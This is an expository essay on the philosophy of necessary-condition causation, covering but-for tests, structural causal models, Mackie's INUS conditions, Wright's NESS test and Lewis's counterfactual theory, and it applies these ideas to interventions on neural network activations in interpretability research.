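# Necessary-condition causal claims: what they mean, how they can be known, and how they apply to neural networks

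## What it means to call one event necessary for another

A necessary-condition causal claim is a claim that one event would not have happened without another. Courts rely on such claims when they decide whether a crash would have happened if the car's brakes had worked. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how an artificial neural network's internal workings produce its output, rely on them when they report that a network would have answered differently without some part of its computation. Both kinds of claim require evidence about what would have happened without the supposed cause. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what such claims mean and how they can be known. Neural networks are useful for testing these accounts because an experimenter can change any value inside a network and rerun the computation.

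### Necessary, sufficient, and necessary in the circumstances

A condition is necessary for a result if the result cannot occur without it, and sufficient if the result cannot fail to occur with it. An event can be one without being the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) includes an example from the philosopher David Lewis. A prankster wires a bomb to a Geiger counter and a radioactive source, so that the bomb goes off if the counter registers enough clicks within ten minutes. If the bomb does go off, the wiring was necessary for the explosion, since the bomb would not have gone off without it, but it was not sufficient, since radioactive decay is random and the counter might have registered too few clicks.

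Some necessary conditions are not causes. Nobody can write the name "Larry" without writing "rr", but writing those two letters is part of writing the name and so cannot be a cause of it. Lewis therefore restricted his account to distinct events, meaning events that are not identical and where neither is part of the other or implies it.

A cause can also be necessary in every case or only in particular circumstances. An ordinary wood fire always needs oxygen, but it can start without a struck match, since a lighter or lightning will also do. For a particular fire, though, a struck match may have been *necessary in the circumstances*, meaning that with the rest of the situation as it was, the fire would not have happened without it. This could be true because there was no other flame nearby. Most of the necessity claims that people argue about are of this weaker kind.

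"The rest of the situation" cannot mean everything except the match, since without the match there would have been no smoke or ash either. The usual practice is to remove the match, leave alone whatever did not depend on it, and let the consequences follow. An event is a *but-for cause* of an effect if the effect would not have occurred without it, when everything else that depended on the event is also allowed to change.

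The claim about the match is a *token claim*, a claim about one particular occurrence. A *type claim* concerns what generally depends on what. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, illustrates type claims with "smoking causes lung cancer" and token claims with the claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused him to get cancer last year. The two kinds of claim need separate evidence. People who have never smoked get lung cancer, so smoking is not necessary for the disease in general, but it may still be true that David would have stayed healthy if he had not smoked. Smoking can also cause cancer in general while one smoker's tumour has another cause.

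A but-for cause need not be what people would ordinarily call the cause. Oxygen was a but-for cause of the fire, just as the match was. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more remote example, in which a president would not have died as he did if his grandmother had not given birth to his mother, yet we would not call that birth the cause of his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* raises the question of how causes differ from mere background conditions. A claim of necessity does not answer that question, so it is weaker than it may sound.

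### Why a perfect correlation is not necessity

Two events can be perfectly correlated without one being causally necessary for the other. Suppose a barometer falls before every storm and never falls without a storm following. A drop in air pressure causes both the fall and the storm, so the storm would still come if someone jammed the needle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle*, a correlation between A and B seems to indicate that A causes B, that B causes A, or that the two have a common cause. The correlation alone is not enough to tell which.

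On Lewis's reading, the storm does not depend on the barometer. To work out what would have happened if the barometer had not fallen, one keeps the past as it was until about the moment of the imagined change. The pressure has already dropped by then, so the storm would arrive whatever the barometer reads. Someone could instead reason that if the barometer had not fallen, the pressure would not have dropped, and so there would have been no storm. Lewis called this backtracking, because it infers a different past from the imagined change, and he excluded it from causal claims.

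David Hume put both ideas in one passage of his *Enquiry* of 1748. He first defined a cause as an object followed by another, where all objects "similar to the first, are followed by objects similar to the second". He then added, as though he were only rephrasing, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". The first definition describes a regularity across many cases, while the second concerns what would have happened in one case. An event can meet either definition without meeting the other. The barometer in the imaginary town meets only the first, and the struck match meets only the second, since plenty of struck matches go out without setting fire to anything.

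Lewis, in *Causation* (1973, reprinted 2012), wrote that Hume "defined causation twice over", and built his own theory on the second definition, that if the first object had not existed, the second never would have. *Hume Notes Causation* instead takes the two definitions to be the constant conjunction of one type of thing with another and the mind's habit of passing from one to the other. On that reading, the sentence Lewis used would be an explanation of constant conjunction. Hume did not develop that sentence further, so he contributed little more than a formulation to the counterfactual theory.

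### Structural causal models

Words are enough to sort out the barometer. For harder cases most current work uses a *structural causal model*, which is a set of variables with an equation for each that fixes its value by the values of others. Halpern's example is a forest fire, and with shortened names it has three variables:

- L is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not.
- M is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match and 0 if he does not.
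- F is 1 if the forest burns and 0 if it does not.

An outside input determines the values of L and M. If the forest is so damp that a fire starts only with both sources of flame, the equation for the fire is F = min(L, M), the smaller of the two values. If either source is enough, the equation is F = max(L, M), the larger.

| Lightning (L) | Match (M) | Fire if both are needed | Fire if either is enough |
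|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each equation runs in one direction only. F = min(L, M) is a rule for calculating the fire from the lightning and the match, not for calculating the match from the fire.

The *context* is the set of values of the model's outside inputs. If the equations contain no loops, the context determines the value of every other variable. An *intervention* sets a variable's value from outside, so its usual causes no longer determine it. This means replacing the variable's equation with a constant and leaving every other equation alone. Suppose the context is one in which lightning strikes and the arsonist drops his match, and we intervene to set M to 0. If the forest needs both to burn, there is no fire, so the match was a but-for cause. If either is enough, the forest still burns, so the match was not a but-for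 cause.

The barometer example shows how changing the context differs from intervening. Let P be low pressure, B the fall of the barometer's needle, and S the storm. P is the outside input, and the equations are B = P and S = P. Changing the context from P = 1 to P = 0 removes both the fall and the storm, which is the pattern an observer sees over the years. Intervening to set B to 0 while P stays at 1 removes the fall but leaves the storm, and only this operation tests whether the fall was necessary for the storm.

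Whether one event counts as necessary for another in a model of this kind depends on which variables the modeler included. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a gas grill using variables for the knob, the igniter, the flame and the meat. It has no variable for oxygen, although there would be no flame without it, and the equations hold only when there is enough oxygen. Anyone who uses such a model to support a claim of necessity therefore has to defend the choice of variables on grounds outside the model.

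### A neural network in the same terms

A simple neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron has a value called its activation. To compute a layer's activations, the computer multiplies the activations of the layer before by a table of weights W, adds constants called biases b, and applies a simple non-linear function σ to each result:

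new activations = σ(W × previous activations + b)

Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, treats such a network as a structural causal model in which the input supplies the outside values, the activations are the variables, and the weights, biases and σ determine the equations. The input is therefore the context. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) presents this framing as standard and extends it to the other things a modern network computes, such as attention patterns, which determine how much each position in a text draws on the others. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) states that a given input and intervention always produce the same activations and output.

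A toy network illustrates this correspondence. It has one input x and two hidden neurons, with the equations h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 2). Its output is y = 2h₁ − h₂, and it answers "yes" if y is above zero. In the context x = 3, the activations are 3 and 1, y is 5, and the answer is "yes". Setting h₁ to 0 while leaving the other equations alone lowers y to −1 and changes the answer to "no". Setting h₂ to 0 instead raises y to 6, and the answer is still "yes". So in this context the first neuron's activation was necessary for the answer, and the second's was not. Unlike the lightning in the forest fire example, which either strikes or does not, an activation can take many values, and it is not obvious which of them counts as its absence. The choice matters here because setting h₁ to 1 rather than 0 gives y = 1, which leaves the answer as "yes".

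When a network's weights are taken as given, a token claim is about one input, and a type claim is about a range of inputs, usually a sample of texts or images of some kind. Claims about training need a larger causal model that includes the process that produces the weights.

Anyone who writes equations for a forest fire is guessing at how forests work, whereas the equations for a neural network are the ones the computer carries out. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) therefore describes networks as complete causal graphs, which fully account for how any valid input becomes an output. But that account is in terms of numbers, and people usually want to make claims about something more meaningful, such as a concept or a piece of knowledge. Bleher points out that the same neuron, with the same weights, can appear to represent a single feature of the input under one description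 and a mixture of features under another, and that any meanings are ones we assign. The exact equations therefore do not determine which variables a claim should be about.

### Two ways to fail the but-for test

The right-hand column of the fire table shows a difficulty for the but-for test. When lightning and a match are both present and either is enough to start the fire, removing one does not prevent it, so neither is a but-for cause. This is called *overdetermination*, which occurs when two or more causes operate together and each is enough for the effect by itself.

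In *Kingston v. Chicago & N. W. Ry. Co*, a Wisconsin Supreme Court case, Justice Owen (1927) described two fires, one set by sparks from a railway locomotive and the other of unknown origin. They joined 940 feet north of the plaintiff's property, and the united fire destroyed it. Either fire alone would have done the same, so the property would have burned without the railway's fire and also without the other one. By the plain test, neither fire made the difference, which is a strange conclusion given that fire destroyed the property.

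The court held the railway liable for the whole loss, partly because if each of two wrongdoers could plead the other's wrong as a defence, both would escape liability and the innocent party would bear the loss. This is an argument about justice, and Owen was not inclined to criticise the doctrine that excuses a wrongdoer whose fire joins one started by lightning, even though the house would burn in the same way. The ruling therefore settles who pays but leaves open whether each fire was a cause, and in what sense.

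In the other story, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If it hadn't, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. This is a case of *preemption*, in which one cause produces the effect and a backup that would otherwise have produced it is cut off. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, since the bottle would have shattered without it. Yet people have little doubt that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not. They are less sure about the two fires, and Lewis thought such symmetrical cases unsuitable for testing a theory because they do not elicit clear judgements.

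In Mueller's rock-throwing example, the case is one of overdetermination if the rocks strike together and preemption if Suzy's lands first. The but-for test gives the same result for both. So does the simplest structural model, which has one variable for each throw and one for the bottle, because its equation has the same form as the forest fire's, where either cause is enough. Halpern notes that this model does not distinguish Suzy's role from Billy's, and he adds variables for whose rock actually hits. The same problem arises in neural networks, since some contain components that take over when another one fails.

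### What the positions disagree about

Accounts of necessity differ over what makes such a claim true. It might be a regularity that the particular case falls under, a fact about what would have happened in that case without the cause, or a fact about what changes when someone sets the cause from outside. Hume's passage contains the first two, and the barometer example shows that they are different.

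They also differ over what to hold fixed when removing the cause. In the barometer case, it was the past that was held fixed. Holding the past fixed does not help with Suzy and Billy, because Billy has already thrown or is about to. Any theory that counts Suzy's throw as a cause must therefore specify which further facts to hold fixed, and why.

The remaining disagreement is about how anyone could know. David has only one life, and nobody can rerun it without the cigarettes, so the evidence has to come from other people, who differ from him in many ways. Mueller observes that rival theories appeal partly because counterfactuals are hard to obtain from observation, and that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in a network because the researcher controls the whole computation. This is a large advantage, but it mainly helps with knowing whether a claim is true. A researcher who can set any activation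 to any value must still decide which one to change, what value to give it, and which others to leave as they were.

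## The regularity view: a necessary part of a sufficient set

Hume's first definition of a cause requires that events like the effect always follow events like the cause. Few ordinary causes meet this requirement. Many short circuits, for example, don't start fires. John Stuart Mill addressed this problem in 1843 by including more in the cause. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) presents his theory, the cause is all the factors that together are enough for the effect, including the absence of anything that would have prevented it. Mill also required the regularity to be a law of nature, so a cock that crows before every sunrise does not count as a cause of the sunrise.

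But fire investigators pick out one item rather than report a total cause, and Mill's account does not explain what is special about that item. The philosopher J. L. Mackie supplied that explanation.

### The short circuit and the house fire

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, imagined experts who trace a house fire to an electrical short circuit. They know that the short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. Nor was it sufficient, since there would have been no fire without flammable material nearby, or if a sprinkler had been in the right spot. Mackie suggested they mean that the short circuit belonged to a set of conditions that was enough for the fire, and that the rest of the set would not have produced the fire by itself. He called such a factor an *INUS condition*, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is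 itself unnecessary but sufficient.

Let A be the short circuit and E the fire. Let X be the conditions that combined with the short circuit, such as flammable material and no sprinkler, and let Y be all the other combinations that would be enough for a fire. Then:

(A and X) or Y if and only if E

A is an INUS condition of E if this is true and neither A nor X is sufficient alone. The claim that the short circuit caused this particular fire also requires that A and X were both present, and that no combination in Y without A was complete. This fits what investigators do, since they rule out the oil stove as well as finding the fault.

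The claim is only that the formula holds for some X and some Y, so someone can make it without knowing what X and Y are. Mackie called the resulting laws "gappy" and thought this was a strength of the account, because most causal knowledge is incomplete in the same way. We know that sweets rot teeth without being able to list everything else that has to be true of the teeth.

The formula also holds only against a background, which Mackie called the causal field. Someone who asks what caused a man's skin cancer may want to know why he developed it now and not earlier. The field is then the man's own life, and a dose of radiation can be the cause. Someone else may want to know why he developed it when other men who received the same radiation did not. The radiation is then part of the field and cannot be the cause. Mackie admitted that the choice between placing a feature in the field and counting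 it as a condition is largely arbitrary. A modeler makes a similar choice when deciding which variables to include.

### What the factor is necessary for

An INUS condition is necessary to a set of conditions that are together sufficient for the effect. In the set "short circuit, flammable material, no sprinkler", the other two items are not enough for a fire without the short circuit, whether or not the house would have burned anyway. Even calling the short circuit necessary to the set is slightly too strong, since some other factor might combine with those two items just as well. Mackie therefore preferred to call such a factor "nonredundant".

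In simple cases an INUS cause is also necessary in the circumstances. If nothing in Y was present, and nothing in Y would have come about without the short circuit, then there would have been no fire without the short circuit. Mackie read such counterfactual statements as condensed arguments rather than rejecting them. The premises here are true general regularities, facts about the house, and the supposition that there was no short circuit, and the conclusion is that the house did not catch fire. According to *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, his 1974 book treated "necessary in the circumstances" as central to our idea of causation.

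When there is a backup, a cause can be a necessary part of a sufficient set without being necessary for the effect. In one of the cases Mackie discussed, Smith and Jones commit a crime, but if they had not, the head of their criminal organisation would have sent others to do it. Their act therefore fails the but-for test. Mackie still counted it as the cause because it belonged to the only sufficient set that was fully present.

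Most people would give this answer, but Mackie's theory probably does not support it. Let X be whatever Smith and Jones needed to succeed, and Z the boss's readiness to send replacements. X and Z were both present, and together they guarantee the crime whatever Smith and Jones do. So there was a complete sufficient set that did not include their act, and by Mackie's own conditions the act was not a cause. To avoid this result, the theory needs a way to distinguish how the crime came about from how it merely could have.

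### How a single comparison can support the claim

One attraction of Mackie's account is that it explains how anyone could discover a cause from very little evidence. Suppose a piece of blue litmus paper turns red just after someone dips it in a liquid, and nothing else that might matter has changed. Mackie assumes that some combination of a limited range of factors is both necessary and sufficient for such paper to turn red. The argument then runs as follows:

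1. Before the dip the paper was blue, so no sufficient set was complete.
2. Nothing but the dip has changed, so any set that does not include the dip is still incomplete.
3. The paper is now red, so some sufficient set is complete.
4. That set must include the dip.

The dip is therefore at least an INUS condition. Further trials would show whether it is more than that, for instance whether it is sufficient alone.

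A controlled experiment follows the same reasoning, with the control case in place of the undipped paper. The barometer's perfect record proves little because the needle and the air pressure both change between a calm day and a stormy one. When two factors change together, the argument shows only that there is a cause among them. Repetition does not help if the two always change together. Mackie thought that dipping more papers does help, because each trial makes it less likely that some unnoticed change keeps happening at the moment of the dip.

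All of this assumes that nothing else relevant has changed. An observer can look for another difference and find none, but Mackie accepted that this supports the assumption without proving it.

### The NESS test and the merged fires

Mackie's requirement that no other sufficient set be complete is a problem when two causes operate together. If lightning strikes a barn full of straw just as a tramp throws a lit cigarette butt into it, each event completes a sufficient set, so by this requirement neither is a cause of the fire. Mackie accepted this result because he thought people hesitate to call either one the cause.

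Courts still have to reach a decision. In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a similar test without that requirement and called it NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the test counts a condition as a cause if it belonged to a set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the effect and would not have been sufficient without it.

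In the *Kingston* case, two fires merged and destroyed the property. The railway's fire, the fuel along its path, and the absence of anything to stop it were together enough to do this. The other conditions in that set were not enough without the railway's fire, so it was a cause under the NESS test. The other fire was a cause for the same reason. Neither fire passes the but-for test, because the property would still have burned if only one fire were removed. The NESS test gives a different result because we remove each fire from a set of conditions that doesn't include the other fire.

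The freedom to choose the list creates a problem in the case of Suzy and Billy, however. Billy's throw was accurate, so given his throw and an intact bottle, the bottle was certain to shatter, even though Suzy's rock was the one that hit it. His throw therefore seems to be a necessary element of a sufficient set. Wright answers that the set must be *causally* sufficient, meaning it must satisfy the "if" part of a causal law whose "then" part describes the effect. Billy's throw doesn't satisfy the "if" part of a law about rocks hitting bottles, because his rock never hit the bottle.

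This is a reasonable answer for a court, which can take causal laws for granted. It is less satisfactory as a theory of what causation is, because the explanation itself uses the word "causal". As the encyclopedia points out, Wright's test explains causation in non-causal terms only if someone first explains causal laws in non-causal terms.

### The factory hooters

The main objection to the regularity view is that two effects of a common cause can count as cause and effect under it. By Mackie's formula, if a short circuit is an INUS condition of a fire, the fire is also at least an INUS condition of the short circuit, because a fire with no other source present guarantees that there was a short circuit. We can therefore reason back from one effect to the common cause, then forward to the other effect.

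Mackie's own example, adapted from Bertrand Russell, has factory hooters that sound in Manchester at five o'clock, shortly before workers in London stop work. Some letters help:

- T: it is five o'clock.
- H: the Manchester hooters sound.
- W: the London workers stop work.
- J: whatever else the hooters need in order to sound at five.
- K: anything that would make the hooters sound at another time.
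- Q: whatever else the Londoners need in order to stop work at five.
- R: anything else that would make the Londoners stop work.

The two regularities are:

(T and J) or K if and only if H

(T and Q) or R if and only if W

Suppose the hooters sound, K is absent and Q is present. Since K is absent, the hooters can only be sounding because it is five o'clock, and given Q, five o'clock is enough for the Londoners to stop work. So "H, not K, and Q" is sufficient for W, and none of its three members is redundant. The sounding of the Manchester hooters is therefore an INUS condition of the Londoners stopping work. Requiring that no other sufficient set be complete does not help, because it would disqualify five o'clock as well as the hooters.

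*A Regularity Theory of Causation* (Andreas and Günther, 2024) shows that a joint effect of this kind also passes the NESS test, at least if the test requires only lawful sufficiency.

Mackie concluded that his regularity theory was at best incomplete, and added a requirement that the cause be causally prior to the effect. As a first approximation, one event is prior to another if an agent could in principle have prevented the second by preventing the first. Silencing the Manchester hooters would not keep anyone in London at work, so the hooters do not meet this requirement. But this is close to a but-for test in which an intervention removes the supposed cause, and it no longer relies on regularities. Mackie's final version drops the agent and counts one event as prior to another if at some time the first was already fixed while the second was not, but he did not think this analysis succeeded.

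### Stripping out redundant conditions

Baumgartner argues in *Regularity Theories Reassessed* that most criticism since Mackie's book targets over-simplified versions of the view. The best reply to the hooters counterexample supports his claim. Mackie required that each sufficient set contain nothing redundant, and in 2001 Graßhoff and May added that the list of sufficient sets must contain nothing redundant either.

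With the hooters included, the full condition for the Londoners to stop work is:

(H and not K and Q) or (T and Q) or R if and only if W

If we delete the set that contains the hooters, the formula is still true, because T and Q are both present whenever that set is complete. With that set restored and "T and Q" deleted instead, the formula is false if there has been a day when the Manchester hooters broke down and the Londoners stopped at five as usual. So the hooters are redundant, unlike the clock. This result depends only on what has actually happened, so nobody has to imagine silencing the hooters.

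The reply must assume that the facts are varied enough. Andreas and Günther state this as the requirement that every type of effect has more than one alternative type of cause. If the hooters sounded at five o'clock without fail and at no other time, H and T would always occur together, and one could delete either of them. The same is true of the barometer and the air pressure. Baumgartner's later version of the theory allows further factors to distinguish the two, such as somebody who jams the needle, and requires a real cause to stay nonredundant however many factors one adds. Andreas and Günther think the assumption is probably true of our world, but they object that a theory of causation should also work in a world where some event has only one possible cause.

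Their own theory starts from regularities with the redundant parts removed, and keeps only the direct ones, which do not skip an intermediate factor. Roughly, a cause is an event from which one can infer the effect by following these regularities forward through events that actually occurred. Billy's backup throw therefore does not count as a cause, because the inference from it to the shattered bottle has to go through his rock hitting the bottle, which did not happen.

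To prevent backward inferences, Andreas and Günther use an operation they call a setting, which replaces the regularity for a factor with the plain fact about that factor. This is much like an intervention in a structural causal model, except that a setting uses only what actually happened. The theory also assumes that one can always determine which way a regularity runs, either from the order of events in time or by adding factors, and it requires a cause to deviate from some norm. The theory aims to explain causation without using causal notions. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a difficulty that the same two philosophers raised in separate work, which is that a theory of this kind cannot both achieve this aim and apply to the scenarios that philosophers usually discuss.

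### Sufficiency defined by interventions

The alternative is to start from the equations of a structural causal model instead of trying to build everything from regularities. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) does this for the idea behind NESS, though not for Wright's own reading of it. A set of values is sufficient for an effect if the effect follows when one sets the variables to those values by intervention. This definition does not specify what the other variables may do, and Beckers distinguishes three ways to specify it.

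| Kind of sufficiency | When a set of values is sufficient for the effect |
|---|---|
| Weak | The effect follows if one leaves all other variables alone |
| Direct | The effect follows whatever values the other variables take |
| Strong | A chain of directly sufficient steps leads from the set to the effect |

Each of the three notions of sufficiency can apply to every context or only to the actual one, which makes six definitions. "Necessary element" also has two readings. On the contrastive reading, the set would not have been sufficient if the element had taken some other value. On the minimal reading, the set is not sufficient without the element. Beckers combines the six definitions with the two readings to get twelve definitions of an actual cause. One is impossible to satisfy, several are equivalent, and one matches Halpern's 2015 definition.

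Beckers's preferred definition uses strong sufficiency and the contrastive reading. In the forest where either lightning or a match is enough, the match guarantees a fire whether or not lightning strikes, but its absence does not. The match was therefore a cause, and so was the lightning, by the same reasoning. With weak sufficiency in every context, Billy's throw would also count as a cause, because the bottle shatters in every context where he throws. Strong sufficiency excludes his throw because each step in the chain has to use values that the variables actually had.

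The definition also excludes some things that could have contributed. In an example that Beckers takes from Halpern and Pearl, one man loads a second man's gun, the second man does not fire, and a third shoots the prisoner dead. The loaded gun and the failure to fire are not sufficient for the death. Adding the third man's shot makes the set sufficient, but the loading is not necessary to that set, so it is not a cause under the definition.

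Another of Beckers's examples shows that a cause under the preferred definition need not be necessary for its effect, even when other variables are held fixed. A parcel can illustrate the example. Once someone dispatches the parcel, it is certain to arrive. If it has an express label, it goes by air. If it has no label, a further variable decides between road and rail. The label and the dispatch together fix the route and so the arrival, whereas the dispatch without a label does not fix any one route. The preferred definition therefore counts the label as a cause of the arrival. Yet the parcel would have arrived without the label, and no way of holding the other variables fixed makes the arrival depend on it. Beckers finds it plausible both that the label is a cause and that it is not.

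Beckers places the preferred definition within the counterfactual approach. This seems right, because checking direct sufficiency requires knowing what the forest would do under every combination of lightning and match, including combinations that may never have occurred. A regularity theorist could reply that the equations only summarise what regularly happens. But then one has to infer the equations from actual events, which requires assumptions like those of Andreas and Günther about alternative causes and the direction of each regularity. If one instead takes the equations as given, the definition keeps the form of Mackie's account, a necessary part of a sufficient set, but drops the claim that causation consists in regularities.

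## The counterfactual view: what would have happened without the cause

By 1973 philosophers had revised the regularity theory many times, and Lewis thought it was time to try something else. He went back to Hume's second definition, which most philosophers had not pursued because nobody had a good account of statements about what would have happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual approach since Mill was to treat "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" as true when A and certain other truths together imply C. The difficulty was deciding which other truths to include. Including everything that is actually true would not work, since one of those truths is that A is not the case. Lewis solved this by comparing possible worlds.

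### Closeness of worlds

A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and our world is one of them. Lewis believed the others are as real as ours. Most philosophers who talk about possible worlds do not believe this, and his account of counterfactuals does not require it.

One world is closer to ours than another if it resembles ours more, once we have weighed all the similarities and differences against each other. Two worlds can tie, but no other world is as close to ours as ours is to itself. On Lewis's truth condition, "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true if

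some world where A and C both hold is closer to ours than any world where A holds and C does not.

The statement is also trivially true if A is impossible. Suppose a struck match started a fire on a clear day with no other flame nearby. In some worlds nobody strikes the match and there is no fire. In others nobody strikes it, but lightning starts the fire anyway. Lightning from a clear sky is an extra departure from what actually happened, so the worlds without a fire are closer. There would therefore have been no fire without the match.

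Lewis did not say exactly how to weigh one kind of similarity against another. He accepted that this makes causal claims somewhat vague, and thought that any correct analysis would have to allow for that vagueness. But he held that similarity in the laws of nature matters a lot and can still be outweighed. A world that contains a small violation of our laws, which he called a miracle, can be very close to ours if it matches ours exactly over a large stretch of space and time.

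### Dependence between distinct events

An event E *causally depends* on another event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. When both events actually happened, the first condition is true because our world is the closest one in which C occurs. We then only need to check the second condition, which is the but-for test.

The requirement that the two be distinct events excludes laws as well as the case of "Larry" and "rr". The planets would have moved differently if the law of gravitation had contained a different constant, but Lewis did not count this as causal dependence, since a law is not an event. In *Causation as Influence* (2004), Lewis also warned against describing an event by too many facts about other times and places. Events decades earlier helped cause him to give a lecture, but they did not cause him to give it in the place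 where he had once been a student, even though that description was true partly because of them.

### Why the storm does not depend on the barometer

The ban on backtracking keeps the barometer from counting as a cause of the storm. The truth condition does not mention this ban, so Lewis had to defend it in terms of closeness.

The needle could have stayed up because the pressure was different, or because the barometer failed to register the drop. Lewis argued that the barometer's failure is the smaller departure from actuality, because a barometer is small and delicate compared with the weather. So in the closest worlds where the needle stays up, the pressure still drops and the storm still comes.

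Lewis gave a more general reason for keeping the past as it was. If our laws are deterministic, two worlds that obey them and match up to some moment cannot differ afterwards. We then cannot remove an event without breaking a law or changing the whole past. Lewis thought it absurd that the slightest difference today would mean a different history all the way back. If we have to break a law, it is usually best to break it just before the event we are removing, because this preserves the most history and generally doesn't take a larger miracle than breaking it earlier.

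Stipulating that causes come before their effects would not help, because the needle falls before the storm arrives. Lewis also objected that the stipulation would rule out backward causation by definition and make it pointless to explain the direction of time by the direction of causation.

Lewis considered backtracking an acceptable use of language. When we imagine Caesar in command in the Korean War, we can hold fixed either his knowledge of warfare or the weapons of that war, and both choices are legitimate. For causal claims, though, Lewis's policy was to keep the earlier history fixed, even if that required a miracle. This policy gives the right answer about barometers, but it has not yet been independently justified. A critic could fairly suspect that he chose it because it picks out the events we already regard as causes.

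### Elga's egg

In 1979 Lewis tried to derive the policy from a ranking of worlds that does not mention causes or the direction of time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most important criterion in the ranking is that a world avoid large and varied miracles. The next is that it match our world exactly over as large a region as possible, even if the match requires a small local miracle.

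An earlier objection shows why the size of a miracle matters. If President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world where he presses it and a tiny miracle stops the signal looks much more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied that stopping the signal would not make that world match ours exactly. An exact match would also require erasing every trace of the button press, which would take a large and varied miracle, whereas a small one is enough to make Nixon press the button.

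Lewis took this to be typical, because events leave many traces but seldom have many separate causes that are each sufficient for them. Adam Elga tested the idea in 2000 with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and it is cooked by 8:05. To work out what would have happened if she hadn't cracked it, we compare two candidate worlds. The first matches ours until just before 8:00, when a small miracle stops her, and she has no egg to eat. In the second, she doesn't crack the egg, but everything from 8:05 onwards matches our world exactly. Lewis would say that the second world needs many miracles, a separate one for each trace, such as the egg in the pan, the shell in the bin and her memory of cracking it.

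Elga argued that one small miracle is enough. If the actual events run backwards from 8:05, the egg uncooks and leaps out of the pan, and the shell closes around it. The laws permit this, but it requires an extremely precise arrangement of molecules. If we move a few of them, the egg will almost certainly sit in the pan and cool as we continue backwards. So we can take the state of the world at 8:05, make that change, and use the laws to work out a bizarre past in which the egg got into the pan without Gretta cracking it. The shell and the memory are still there at 8:05, but they came about through extremely unlikely events that break no law.

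If the two worlds are equally close, an ordinary effect no longer depends on its ordinary cause. For it to be true that Gretta would not have eaten the egg if she had not cracked it, some world with neither the cracking nor the meal must be closer than any world with the meal but not the cracking. Elga's world has the meal but not the cracking, so a tie makes the statement false.

Elga's objection casts doubt on Lewis's explanation of why we should hold the past fixed, but doing so is still reasonable. One could adopt the policy without an explanation, which Lewis wanted to avoid, or look for a different explanation. Rival accounts appeal to statistical mechanics (the physics of large collections of particles) or to what agents can bring about.

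### Chains of dependence

The rest of Lewis's theory needs only the ban on backtracking, however one justifies it. Lewis held that, given this ban, counterfactual dependence between distinct actual events is sufficient for causation. He denied that it is necessary, because of preemption.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second holds back on seeing her pull the trigger. If she had not taken aim, the second assassin would have shot the dictator instead, so the death does not depend on her taking aim. It does depend on something in between, though. Consider her bullet halfway to its target:

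1. The bullet would not have been there if she had not taken aim.
2. By then the second assassin has already held back, so without the bullet the dictator would have lived.

The second step relies on the ban on backtracking, which rules out reasoning that without the bullet she would never have fired, and so the second assassin would have. Lewis called a series of events like this, where each depends on the one before, a causal chain. He defined a cause as an event from which such a chain leads to the effect. No chain leads from the second assassin's taking aim to the death, so taking aim was not a cause.

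On this definition each link is necessary in the circumstances for the next, but the first event need not be necessary for the last. Chains also don't solve the case of Suzy and Billy. The flight of Suzy's rock depends on her throw, but the shattering does not depend on that flight, because Billy's rock is on its way too. Lewis called this late preemption, since the backup is cut off only when the effect occurs.

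### The hiker and the boulder

Defining causes by chains makes causation transitive: if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first causes the third. An example from the philosopher Ned Hall, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that this is a mistake. A boulder breaks loose above a hiker, who sees it coming, ducks, and walks on. He would not have ducked without the boulder, and given that the boulder was coming, he would not have walked on without ducking. This forms a chain, so the definition counts the boulder as a cause of his walking on. Yet the boulder threatened his walk, and he would have walked on if it had stayed where it was.

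Lewis accepted that the boulder was a cause. He thought we resist this because we confuse what boulders generally do to hikers with what this one did. That confusion may explain some of the resistance, but not all of it, because the but-for test also concerns this one hiker, and he would have walked on without the boulder.

Other apparent counterexamples to transitivity are easier to answer. Someone throws potassium salts into a fire, the flame turns purple, and the purple flame ignites something nearby. The salts do not seem to have caused the ignition. Cei Maslen replies that the effect in the first link is not the cause in the second. The salts made the flame purple rather than yellow, whereas the ignition happened because there was a flame rather than none. The boulder case has no such mismatch. Lewis still had a strong reason to defend transitivity, since his treatment of the assassins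 depended on it. If he could deal with preemption in some other way, he could accept the boulder case as a counterexample.

### Quasi-dependence

In 1986 Lewis cautiously endorsed another solution. If Suzy threw the same rock along the same path, under the same laws, but Billy were absent, the shattering would depend on her throw. Lewis's idea was that the process itself and the laws determine whether the process is causal, so Suzy's throw must also be a cause when Billy is there. In that case, he said, the shattering *quasi-depends* on her throw. This handles both the assassin and rock examples without requiring causation to be transitive.

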